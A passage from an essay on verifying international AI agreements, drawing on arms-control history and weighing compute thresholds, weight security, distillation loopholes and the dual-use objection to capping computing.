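Agreements about more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons could kill millions, yet the convention against them has almost no verification. Miars and colleagues think politics explains the pattern better than danger does. The top three treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar arsenals and equally strong reasons to inspect each other. The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, and 31 agreements are too few to separate the effect of danger from the effect of having only two parties. The agreements do show that governments have let a rival's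 inspectors into extremely secret places when they got the same access in return.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, examines 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. That drop is too large to dismiss, even though the count gives minor and major agreements equal weight.

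On both analyses, a worldwide AI treaty with deep inspections looks unlikely in the near future. A deal between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, looks more likely, but only if both think they have something to lose. Daley points out that a country confident of winning a lasting lead would gain little from warning its rival. Miars and colleagues expect any early AI agreement to rely on reports, with closer checks only when something triggers them.

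### Whether a limit on compute could last

Many critics think compute is the wrong thing to monitor, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If developers could reach the same ability with a third as many operations each year, they would need only a ninth as many after two years.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 175,000 | 250 MW |
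| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 58,000 | 83 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 19,000 | 28 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6,400 | 9 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 2,100 | 3 MW |

After four years, the run would be close to the smallest that Baker and colleagues' methods can cover, and faster chips would make this happen sooner. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to visit universities and ordinary businesses.

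Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular AI ability from the world forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand a danger and prepare defences before many people can produce it. The largest training runs will probably still need the most chips, even if older models become cheaper to reproduce. If defenders needed more time, states could also limit chip production, at great economic cost. This argument holds if a few years' warning is useful, as it would be for repairing software before many attackers had a model that could find its flaws, but it is less convincing for dangers that have no defence.

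Software is also easy to copy, so inspectors who discover a forbidden model after training may be too late, because the developer can send the weights anywhere. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious runs. The weights of the largest models can take up terabytes, which may make theft easier to notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely guarded data centres.

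That would also help answer the objection that running models may soon matter more than training them. A model can often solve harder problems when given more computing time for each answer, which a cap on training doesn't limit. Later adjustments can also improve a model, typically using less than 1% of the original compute, and a cap may not count them. A developer could also train a forbidden large model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. Baker and colleagues' methods can check large-scale use of models as well as training, but most would miss a stolen model running on a few machines.

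The broadest criticism is that counting and capping make sense for warheads, which have one use, but are the wrong kind of measure for a general-purpose technology. The same chips can train a model to design weapons, translate text or forecast the weather. Ansari cites the scholar Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require control over all such computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Chip limits could also protect the largest companies from competitors, or help an authoritarian government control who may use a computer.

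Nuclear inspectors have faced part of this dual-use problem, since uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. They allow the material and check how it is used, and the proposals for AI would do the same with chips. But no test for a dangerous AI model is as clear as testing a uranium sample. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluations are still at an early stage, so inspectors might prove that a company had run every required test without knowing whether the tests were good enough. The dual-use objection is therefore strongest against a permanent cap on computing operations, and much weaker against a duty to declare the few largest runs, which would leave nearly all other computing alone.
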